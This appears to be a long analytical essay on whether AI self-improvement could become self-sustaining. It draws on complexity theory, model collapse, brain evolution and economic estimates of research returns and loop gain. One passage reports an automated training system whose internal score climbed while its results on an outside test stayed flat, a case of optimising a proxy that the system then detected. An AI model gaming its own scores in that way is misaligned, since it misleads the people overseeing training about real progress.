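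They are also useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. In the easiest case, the problem needed about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin, working with Claude, improved the method enough to lower this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶. The observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down.

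Theorists have more to revise, since Anthropic estimates that over 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many of those papers' results hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every problem whose solutions a computer can guess and check step by step, but the savings are similarly small.

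AI has now disproved a conjectured barrier in complexity theory that the field had widely accepted for 27 years. The result doesn't make any AI system faster, but it weakens the case for a mathematical cap on AI, because many of the barriers in complexity theory are conjectures. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that self-improvement must stall, because it would not rule out approximate methods.

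### Learning from one's own output

A model can write the training material for its successor, which can do the same for the next one. Chen and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Hector Zenil that such a loop can't improve without bound unless it keeps receiving signal from outside, or the system builds and tests explicit models, such as programs or equations. In the version they describe, the outside signal must never dwindle to nothing. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) have since withdrawn that condition as too strong.

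A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If a company trains a successor only to reproduce those probabilities, the best possible result is an exact copy. The successor is usually worse, because it learns from a finite sample that misses some rare items. In the simplest mathematical case, training each generation on a sample of 1,000 items removes on average a thousandth of the remaining variety. After 1,000 generations, about 37 per cent of the original variety is left.

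Mixing in outside data can prevent this, even if its share shrinks towards zero. If it makes up half the training data in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, only a hundredth of the model's original error remains after 99 generations. But if the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error never goes away, because these shares have a finite sum, while those in the first series add up to infinity.

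In this calculation, "error" means distance from the outside data, so the best a model can do is match them. To surpass them, it needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Zenil and colleagues accept many kinds of signal, including sensor readings, experiments, proof checkers and a program's measured running time, none of which requires a person. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules decide who won. More human text may add nothing if the model has already learned what it contains. A model's approval of its own work is also poor evidence, since a rising score may only mean that its outputs match its own judgments more often.

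Chen and colleagues describe a case in which this distinction mattered. People set the objective, but an automated system called A-Evolve-Training then spent several weeks refining a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. Partway through, the system's internal score reached record highs while the model's results on an outside test stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to count a high internal score against a candidate. It finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

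Full RSI would be harder, because an AI that sets its own research agenda also has to devise the tests that show whether its ideas work. The first open problem on Chen and colleagues' list is how much outside signal a loop needs to keep improving. The time it takes to get that signal varies widely. A computer can check many proofs in seconds, but the only reliable test of a new way to train large models may be to train one, which can take months.

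## What evolution suggests about the returns to intelligence

Physical and mathematical limits leave room for far better minds than any that exist today, but a better mind can be possible and still not be worth what it costs. Biology has a long record on that question. Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years, and very few lineages have become intelligent by human standards. As an argument about AI, the record gives something like this:

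1. In every generation some animals have slightly larger or better brains than others, and natural selection spreads whatever leaves more surviving offspring.
2. Most lineages have kept small brains all the same.
3. Brains take a lot of energy to run.
4. So beyond some point extra intelligence usually yields less than it costs, and machines will probably run into the same problem.

The conclusion is a prior, the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing direct evidence about it. Just as a doctor who knows that a disease is rare doubts a single positive test, someone who knows that high intelligence is rare in nature might doubt a single measurement showing that the gains from self-improvement outweigh the resources it uses. Before AI, brains were the only general intelligence anyone could study, so their history should get some weight. How much depends on how strong the premises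 are and how closely machines resemble brains.

The first two premises hold up well, because brains can grow quickly when selection favours it. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* used guppies bred for larger or smaller brains, and the groups differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size after two generations. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, report that the larger-brained females did better at a learning task, though other biologists dispute what that result means. Wild guppies could apparently have evolved larger brains within a few generations if larger brains had left them more offspring. Evolution has also reduced the brains of some animals. Nautilus describes *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle that loses its brain as it matures, although its ancestors kept theirs.

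The human brain also does not seem to have been especially hard to evolve. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a paper on why high intelligence evolved only once, attributes the brain's size and structure mainly to fast fetal brain growth continuing into infancy, which required changes in how a few regulatory genes work. If such a small change was enough, it is odd that it didn't happen in any other lineage, unless it would not have been a net benefit to most animals.

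Parrots, crows and dolphins are partial exceptions. According to *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, they evolved relatively large and complex brains independently, some 20 million years before humans did. So selection has favoured bigger brains many times, but growth nearly always stopped well short of the human level.

### What a brain costs

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reviews the brain's energy use in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy. It has about 86 billion neurons, and each billion uses about 6 kilocalories a day, for a total of 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. This is slightly above the usual figure of 20 watts.

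Each neuron uses about the same amount of energy in mice, monkeys and humans. The last billion neurons therefore need no more energy than the first, whereas each further gain in speed takes more energy as an object approaches the speed of light. The space neurons take up depends on the brain's design. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves get bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain the size of a human one would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. Someone who extrapolated from rodents alone would greatly overestimate how large a primate brain must be to hold a large number of neurons.

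Neurons aren't intelligence, of course. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. But the cost alone may be enough to explain why other apes have smaller brains. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out how long a primate must eat each day to support its body and brain. Their model amounts to one equation:

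H × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

H is the number of hours spent feeding, M is body mass in kilograms, and N is the number of neurons in billions. The left side gives the calories a primate gets from raw food, and the right side gives the calories its body and brain use. Bigger animals eat more per hour, but their needs grow faster than their intake, so a very large body leaves less energy for the brain.

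In Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's model, a 60-kilogram person needs about 1,510 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain, and gets about 218 from each hour of feeding. That person would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day, including 2.4 hours to feed the brain. With twice as many neurons, the total would be 11.6 hours. Gorillas feed for almost 8 hours a day on average and sometimes for 10, which the paper treats as the practical maximum. At 10 hours a day, the maximum is 113 billion neurons, in an animal of 64 kilograms, and at 8 hours it is only 53 billion, in an animal of 24 kilograms. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would already have needed more than 8 hours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel suggest that cooking removed the limit, because cooked food yields more calories and takes less time to eat.

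The role of cooking is disputed. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the model bases its calories per hour on primates that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans probably ate more meat and fat. National Geographic also notes that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which provide few calories for the time they take to eat. The disagreement is over which change in diet provided enough energy for large brains. On either account, food was scarce, and a cleverer gorilla presumably wouldn't have gathered leaves much faster. So extra neurons may not have brought in enough food to fuel themselves, partly because of what gorillas eat.

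### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils

Humans are the main exception to the second premise, and Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from them in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His evidence comes from the hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives a brain volume of 360 to 370 millilitres for the oldest known hominin, from seven million years ago. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived until about three million years ago, averaged 446 millilitres, and members of our species in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, averaged 1,499. Brain volume therefore increased fourfold, and nearly all of that increase came in the last three million years.

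Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder for evolution than the last, the record of human evolution would show progress slowing down. But by his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. He admits that intervals between a few named fossils prove little, and relies more on the broader record of skulls, tools and campfires, which he thinks shows linear or somewhat faster progress.

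Later work partly supports him. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew over time within individual species, and grew faster in the more recent ones. Tattersall and his co-authors instead see an irregular, episodic pattern, and *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* describes a plateau in relative brain size that lasted almost two million years. The researchers divide the fossils into species differently and don't all measure the same thing. Still, none of these accounts describes a pattern in which each step took ten times as long as the one before.

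The speed at which hominin intelligence evolved doesn't alone tell us much about the returns to intelligence, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Hominins that rely on intelligence to survive compete on it more than scorpions do. Yudkowsky accepts that stronger selection could explain the apparent acceleration even if returns stayed steady.

Yudkowsky's better argument is about how bodies use energy. An animal can spend energy on its brain or on other things, such as its immune system, and selection should settle near the point where a little more energy would do equal good in either. If a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking would be of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better brain "algorithms".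 Yet hominin brains grew about fourfold as these algorithms improved, so additional thinking must have been worth the extra energy for most of that time.

The mathematics of selection supports the same conclusion. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes about 8,750. If successive improvements to the brain had helped less and less, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

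This rules out steeply falling returns between an ape's brain and a human's if returns are measured in offspring. But offspring aren't a very good proxy for problem-solving ability. If hominins preferred clever mates, a slight advantage in cleverness could have brought a large advantage in children, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, without making anyone much better at solving problems. He also argues that if returns were falling, other species should have caught up and no single species would dominate, but several did nearly catch up. Tattersall and his co-authors find that brains grew larger independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, and Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 millilitres before the species died out some 40,000 years ago.

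The same test gives a less encouraging result for recent times. Human brains today average 1,330 millilitres, about 11 per cent less than those of our Pleistocene ancestors. Yudkowsky allows for something like this in a footnote, and says it wouldn't mean that people had become stupider. But if brains came to need less energy without getting bigger, that would suggest that the returns to either more brain or more thinking had levelled off.

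### How much culture explains

The modest changes between ape and human brains seem to have had enormous effects, including enabling humans to reach the Moon. But no single brain could have managed that. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. The more of the difference in achievement is due to numbers and accumulated knowledge, the less of it can be attributed to better brains.

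If so, the large return may have been a one-time gain, because a species can start to accumulate knowledge only once. Yudkowsky himself raises this objection. He imagines a hundred million people who go from sharing none of their thinking with one another to sharing 1 per cent. Going from 1 per cent to 99 might multiply what they achieve by much less than that first step did. In that case, an AI somewhat more intelligent than people would have no comparable gain to make.

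He answers that humans have probably not crossed every such threshold. They can't copy a skill directly from one head to another, rewrite their own brains or run long calculations without error. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, which is hard to reconcile with a single threshold in the distant past. He thinks it unlikely that such a young species has already made all the big gains possible.

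That seems right, but it weakens the argument, because the fossils were meant to show that returns stay high. "There may be more thresholds" is a reasonable guess about the future, but the fossils don't support it. The timing of the record also favours culture. Small-brained australopiths invented stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and Tattersall and his co-authors find no accompanying growth in australopith brains. They attribute modern thought to the invention of language in a brain that could already support it, and regard modern thought as a departure from the trend towards larger brains. Farming, writing and science all came after brains had stopped growing.

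Culture doesn't undermine the energy argument, though, because that argument relies on the size of the brain, not on what people did with it. Brain size and culture may still be connected. Püschel and colleagues say that the accelerating trend they found fits theories in which larger brains and culture, technology or language reinforced each other. A bigger brain would then have been worth the energy it used because there was more to learn from other people.

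Language models already learn from a vast store of human writing, so they have had much of the one-time gain from accumulated knowledge before any self-improvement begins. But if humans advanced mainly because many minds shared results, AI systems might gain a lot from running as millions of copies that do the same, even if no single copy were more intelligent.

### From brains to machines

The prior is weakest where it extends from animals to machines. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and a barnacle, which has no use for a brain, does well without one. AI companies select for ability directly, and will pay for gains in mathematical ability that would never have helped anyone raise a child. The fact that more intelligence isn't worth it for a guppy is therefore poor evidence that it isn't worth it for a laboratory.

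The body also constrained brain size. A wide birth canal makes walking on two legs harder, and according to the traditional explanation described in Inference, human babies are so helpless because they have to be born before their heads grow too large. A mother can also give a developing child only so much energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes this limit as well supported for humans and large-brained apes. Yudkowsky doubts that birth was an absolute barrier, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

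Data centres have none of these problems. One megawatt would power 40,000 brains at 25 watts each, and a company that needs more power can buy it, while a hominin with a larger brain had to spend more time eating. The company will run into other limits, such as money and chips, but the hominin record doesn't show where those lie. A company can also copy a trained model, which spreads the cost of an improvement over every copy that uses it, whereas a good brain serves one body and dies with it.

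Natural selection is also slow and has no foresight. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is useless, whereas human engineers can imagine the whole wheel before they build it. He infers that each step towards human intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. If so, the evolutionary record puts an upper limit on the difficulty of reaching human-level intelligence, but not on the difficulty of going beyond it.

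The most important difference between evolution and recursive self-improvement is that better brains hardly ever helped to design the next ones. People used their intelligence to invent agriculture and computers, but couldn't use either to give their children faster neurons. Suppose that each extra unit of intelligence takes the same amount of design work. Under steady pressure from natural selection, intelligence would grow linearly (1, 2, 3, 4). If an AI did the design work itself, at a rate proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence would grow exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8).

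Yudkowsky goes further and expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into very fast growth, with only a narrow band of steady progress in between. So far AI has been in or near that band. Models do a large and growing share of the work on their successors, and progress has been fast but not runaway. This doesn't refute him, since he also thought any AI in the band would be moving towards the breakthrough.

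But his reading of the fossils has the same problem as the prior it opposes. If the number of offspring is a poor measure of what intelligence is worth to a laboratory, that is true whether it suggests high returns or low ones. Evolution makes it hard to believe that the difficulty of increasing intelligence rises sharply just below the human level, but it provides little other evidence for either side.

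### Evolution's own feedback loops

The software engineer Steve Newman thinks evolution did have feedback. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he says that a fitter species tends to have a larger population, which produces more mutations, some of which make it fitter still. Mutation rates and the ways animals choose mates also evolve, so evolution has been improving the process by which it works. None of this led to a "biological singularity". Newman gives other examples of feedback loops that didn't run away, such as teachers who train better teachers, and chips that run the software for designing better chips.

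This is a fair correction to the claim that intelligence never fed back into brains. Choosing a clever mate does influence the next generation's brains, if only by reshuffling existing genes. Newman's examples also show how easily a feedback loop can have a gain below one. In one, a company spends $5 million to make a $10 million manufacturing process 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company takes more than 16 years to recover its investment and has nothing left to speed up the next round.

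But the biological loops had limits that software doesn't share. Food and territory cap the population, and most mutations are harmful, so a higher mutation rate soon does more harm than good. In humans, each cycle takes twenty years or more, however intelligent the parents are, and a loop with a fixed minimum cycle time can't produce a singularity. The absence of a singularity in nature is therefore weak evidence that a loop that takes months, and might get shorter, couldn't produce one, and it is no evidence against years of fast growth that then level off, which is what most people who expect an explosion have in mind.

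Newman's broadest version of the argument is that no recursive process in billions of years can have got completely out of control, because the Earth still exists in its current form. This overlooks a selection effect, since nobody would be here to count such a process if it had destroyed the conditions for life. Still, every loop people know of has met a limit. Newman uses this observation modestly, as he thinks AI could be the first exception and that nobody can yet tell.

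### How far measurements could move the prior

Someone who takes the evolutionary argument seriously might start with odds of 4 to 1 that the loop fades, a probability of 80 per cent. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Now suppose a study of AI research finds a loop gain above one. Studies of its kind get this result 80 per cent of the time when the loop can sustain itself, and 20 per cent of the time when it can't, so the result is four times as likely if the loop sustains itself. By Bayes' rule, this divides the odds of fading by four, which makes them even. A second study with the same result, equally good and independent of the first, would make the odds 4 to 1 that the loop sustains itself. If the first study had found a gain below one, the odds of fading would have risen to 16 to 1.

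So two good measurements could reverse a prior that looked quite strong, but more would be needed if they were less reliable. If a study has a 60 per cent chance of finding a gain above one when the true gain is above one, and a 40 per cent chance when it isn't, that finding multiplies the odds by only 1.5. It would take four such findings to make a self-sustaining loop more likely than not, and the studies would have to be independent. Four studies that use the same data, or that all leave out the compute needed for experiments, might provide little more evidence than one.

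Because food, childbirth and offspring explain so much of the evolutionary record, starting odds of 4 to 1 are probably too strong. If the starting odds were 3 to 2, a single good study that found a gain above one would raise the chance of a self-sustaining loop to 73 per cent.

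## Whether discoveries get harder faster than AI researchers get better

Economists have measured how quickly discoveries get harder in several industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth in a technology as the number of researchers working on it multiplied by the progress each of them makes. They compare how fast each technology improved with how much research went into it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by researchers' pay, so that higher salaries don't look like more research.

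Computer chips are the best-known example from Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an early version of their paper, puts the fall in output per researcher at about 6.8 per cent a year, enough to halve it every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, where American research on better corn seed grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while corn yields only roughly doubled. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found that ideas were getting harder to find there too.

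### Harder, but not always too hard

A fully automated loop stalls only if the return to research, r, is below one, which means that each doubling of the technology takes more than twice as much research as the one before. The chip figures that sceptics such as Thorstad cite against an intelligence explosion therefore support their case only if they imply an r below one.

Chips did very well by that test. Research effort doubled about every ten years, and chip density doubled five times in the same period, so r was about 5. Each doubling of density took only about 15 per cent more research than the last. If doubling chip density had also doubled the amount of chip research, progress would have accelerated. For corn, research effort doubled four and a half times while yields doubled once, so r was about 0.2.

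Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give similar figures for hardware, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, though both may be somewhat too high. So ideas got harder to find in both chips and corn, but r was well above the threshold of one for chips and well below it for corn. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from a recent economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't mean that r is below one.

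### Returns measured in software

Chip density and corn yields are poor guides to AI software, so researchers have looked at the returns to research on algorithms instead. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares efficiency gains with growth in research effort in several fields. The table combines its ranges with central estimates from the same research group, Epoch AI, as reported by Eth and Davidson.

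| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a common method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.3–3.1 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, except the one for chess, which is a 95 per cent interval calculated from the reported standard error. Only the range for logic solvers excludes 1.

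The ranges also leave out much of the uncertainty, because nobody knows what to count as research effort. For chess, the count could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who writes game-playing software. The narrower count usually grows much faster, because it starts from a smaller number, and faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r. Some progress also comes from work in other fields. The leading chess program, Stockfish, became much more efficient in 2020 when it adopted neural networks, a technique developed in large part by people who had never worked on chess. Erdil and colleagues admit that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.

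Eth and Davidson raised these estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4, because improvements made after a model's initial training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might each double r. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments and an AI working on a fixed stock of chips would not. These adjustments are about as large as the estimates themselves, so the final range depends heavily on Eth and Davidson's judgement.

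Most later estimates are in a similar range, but several share data or methods. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses a software return of 1.25, taken from Erdil and his co-authors. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, as listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). The language-model figure is the most relevant of all these estimates and, among those for AI, the most favourable to a self-sustaining loop. But like the others, it describes a period in which people did nearly all the research.

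### A calibration of the whole loop

The return to research is only one link. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the others as well. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single score. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

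Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, so the product exceeds one only if u exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

To estimate u, the paper compares two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code, and studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points produced the entire fourfold gain, then

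u = ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research at Anthropic would have had to become e^(16/6.5) times as productive, which is nearly twelvefold.

### How firm the inputs are

r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper takes both to triple every year, which gives ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. The efficiency estimate dates from 2024 and covers only the initial training of language models released up to 2023. For effort, the paper averages the growth of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each. Nobody outside the companies knows these weights, but they would hardly matter if all three inputs tripled every year, as staff and total compute roughly have.

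Inference compute for research has probably grown much faster, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Once that share is no longer tiny, total effort grows faster than threefold a year, and the same progress in algorithms implies a lower r. Dividing the two growth rates also gives the right answer only while efficiency grows at a steady pace, so the method would become unreliable when the loop began to accelerate.

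The figure of 6.5 is the slope of a line through models' ECI scores plotted against the logarithm of their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider it the best measured of the inputs. Using it means assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute would, which may be wrong if many algorithms work well only in large models.

The input u is by far the weakest. The paper calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because they still have to wait for experiments.

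But an average over 16 points could also be too low for the present, since the first few points may have helped much less than the last few. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, u would be 17 per cent over those eight, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

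The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects a sudden rise in AI's research ability. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains that people have missed. If Patel is right, the average performance of past models would be a poor guide to the next one. Progress would still depend on how long the easy gains last.

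### If efficiency grows tenfold a year

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve but calibrate the loop with only one. The following table is a recalculation that does not appear in their paper. It keeps the slope of 6.5 and the tripling of research effort, and changes only the growth of efficiency and the productivity gain over the 16 points.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop gain if researchers became 4 times as productive | Loop gain if they became twice as productive |
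|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The last row uses a February 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers improvements at every stage of building a model. This estimate raises r to ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent that fell well short in the original calculation now exceeds the threshold. With a fourfold productivity gain, the loop breaks even when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year.

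But the tenfold estimate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, a tenfold improvement in algorithms each year should add 15 ECI points a year, and the usual four- to fivefold growth in training compute should add another 9 or 10. Anthropic's models gained only 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, released more than a year later. If efficiency had tripled each year, it would have added 7 points a year, which fits the scores much better. Unless Anthropic's training compute barely grew in that time, either the tenfold figure is too high for whatever the ECI measures, or better algorithms add fewer points than the equivalent increase in compute. Either way, the loop gain in the last row is too high.

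If research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, r would be 1.4 even with tenfold growth in efficiency, and the loop gain would drop to 0.81. So the paper's finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining holds under most plausible changes to a single input, but not all.

### Why Naam sees a larger gap

In an essay published later the same month, Naam claims that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop need only be 1.8 times stronger. A less generous value of u is enough to explain the difference, because their calculation counts in full a fourfold gain that they don't believe.

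Their paper describes another way to estimate u, starting from how much companies spend on running AI for research. Older studies of the trade-off between a model's quality and the number of copies suggest that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the earlier model. But if a company divides its budget sensibly, 1 per cent more AI labour adds to total research only in proportion to AI labour's share of the budget. With a share of 10 per cent, u is between 1.5 and 3 per cent, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, as Naam claims.

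No company has published the share of its budget that it spends on AI labour. If that share rose to half, u would be between 7.5 and 15 per cent, and the loop gain would be between about 0.5 and 1 if r stayed at 1. A gap as large as Naam's is therefore plausible for a company that spends little on AI labour, but it could shrink quickly if the company moved more of its budget there, even if the models didn't improve. Naam says that better data could change the conclusion.

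In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments with groups of AI agents that adding agents solves many problems faster but helps very little on harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If this holds for AI research, it is strong evidence against a self-improvement loop that depends on running ever more copies of a model, but much weaker evidence against one in which each new model can do things that no number of its predecessors could.

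### Two returns, both of which must exceed one

Tadepalli's model separates improvements in efficiency on tasks that AI can already do from improvements in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses recent data to estimate a return for each.

The efficiency return is the logarithmic growth of efficiency divided by the logarithmic growth of research effort. Tadepalli estimates from four sources that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. For research effort, Tadepalli uses the growth in AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that return, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the loop needs.

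Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI completes with 50 per cent probability. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert this into a share of research, Tadepalli uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's own test, on the assumption that real research has a similar mix of long and short ones. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do. The capability return is then

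(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The value 1.31 measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and 1.93 is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the horizon. Only 0.46 of that growth counts, because the rest came from more compute, not better software. The value 0.61 measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and 0.86 is again the growth of research effort.

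All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability return did in 37 per cent, only the efficiency return did in 7 per cent, and neither did in the other 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published estimates. The better-supported finding is that the efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 per cent of the draws.

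METR's tests may overstate AI's abilities. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research, and that this length is growing more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Even so, with the other inputs at their central values, the capability return would fall below one only if the horizon took more than about 15 months to double, compared with just over four in METR's data.

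The efficiency return has almost no margin. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort. If effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 0.84. Estimates of efficiency growth also vary widely. One, based on the falling price of running AI models on a set of science questions, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only training improvements that would also help a small model, is about 9 per cent a year. No draw with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

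Tadepalli's roughly even split is consistent with the loop gain of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research to sustain acceleration. Tadepalli asks whether acceleration would eventually take hold if recent trends continued on fixed compute, after AI had taken over far more of the work. A loop can fail the first test and pass the second. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could make the second test too easy. It also treats superhuman research judgement only as higher efficiency, which could make the test too hard.

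### Growth spurts

Even if the loop gain is reliably measured to be above one, the rapid growth might be temporary, because AI may be able to improve some algorithms much more than others. In the earlier example of two processes that each use half of a model's training compute, improving only one could at most double overall efficiency. The feedback weakens long before that limit, because a gain in one process raises overall efficiency only in proportion to that process's share of the compute still needed, and that share shrinks as the process improves.

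Suppose the process that AI can improve uses half the compute, and the loop gain through it is 1.2. Once AI has made this process twice as efficient, total compute has fallen from 100 units to 75, and the process accounts for only a third of it. If nothing else has changed, the loop gain is now 0.8. A company that measured the loop gain at the start would have expected the loop to sustain itself, but it no longer does after one doubling of the process's efficiency.

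AI may also run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model in which research resembles picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Many AI agents would strip the lower branches quickly, then slow down until a more capable model could reach higher. From the outside, progress might look like a series of spurts, one for each major release.

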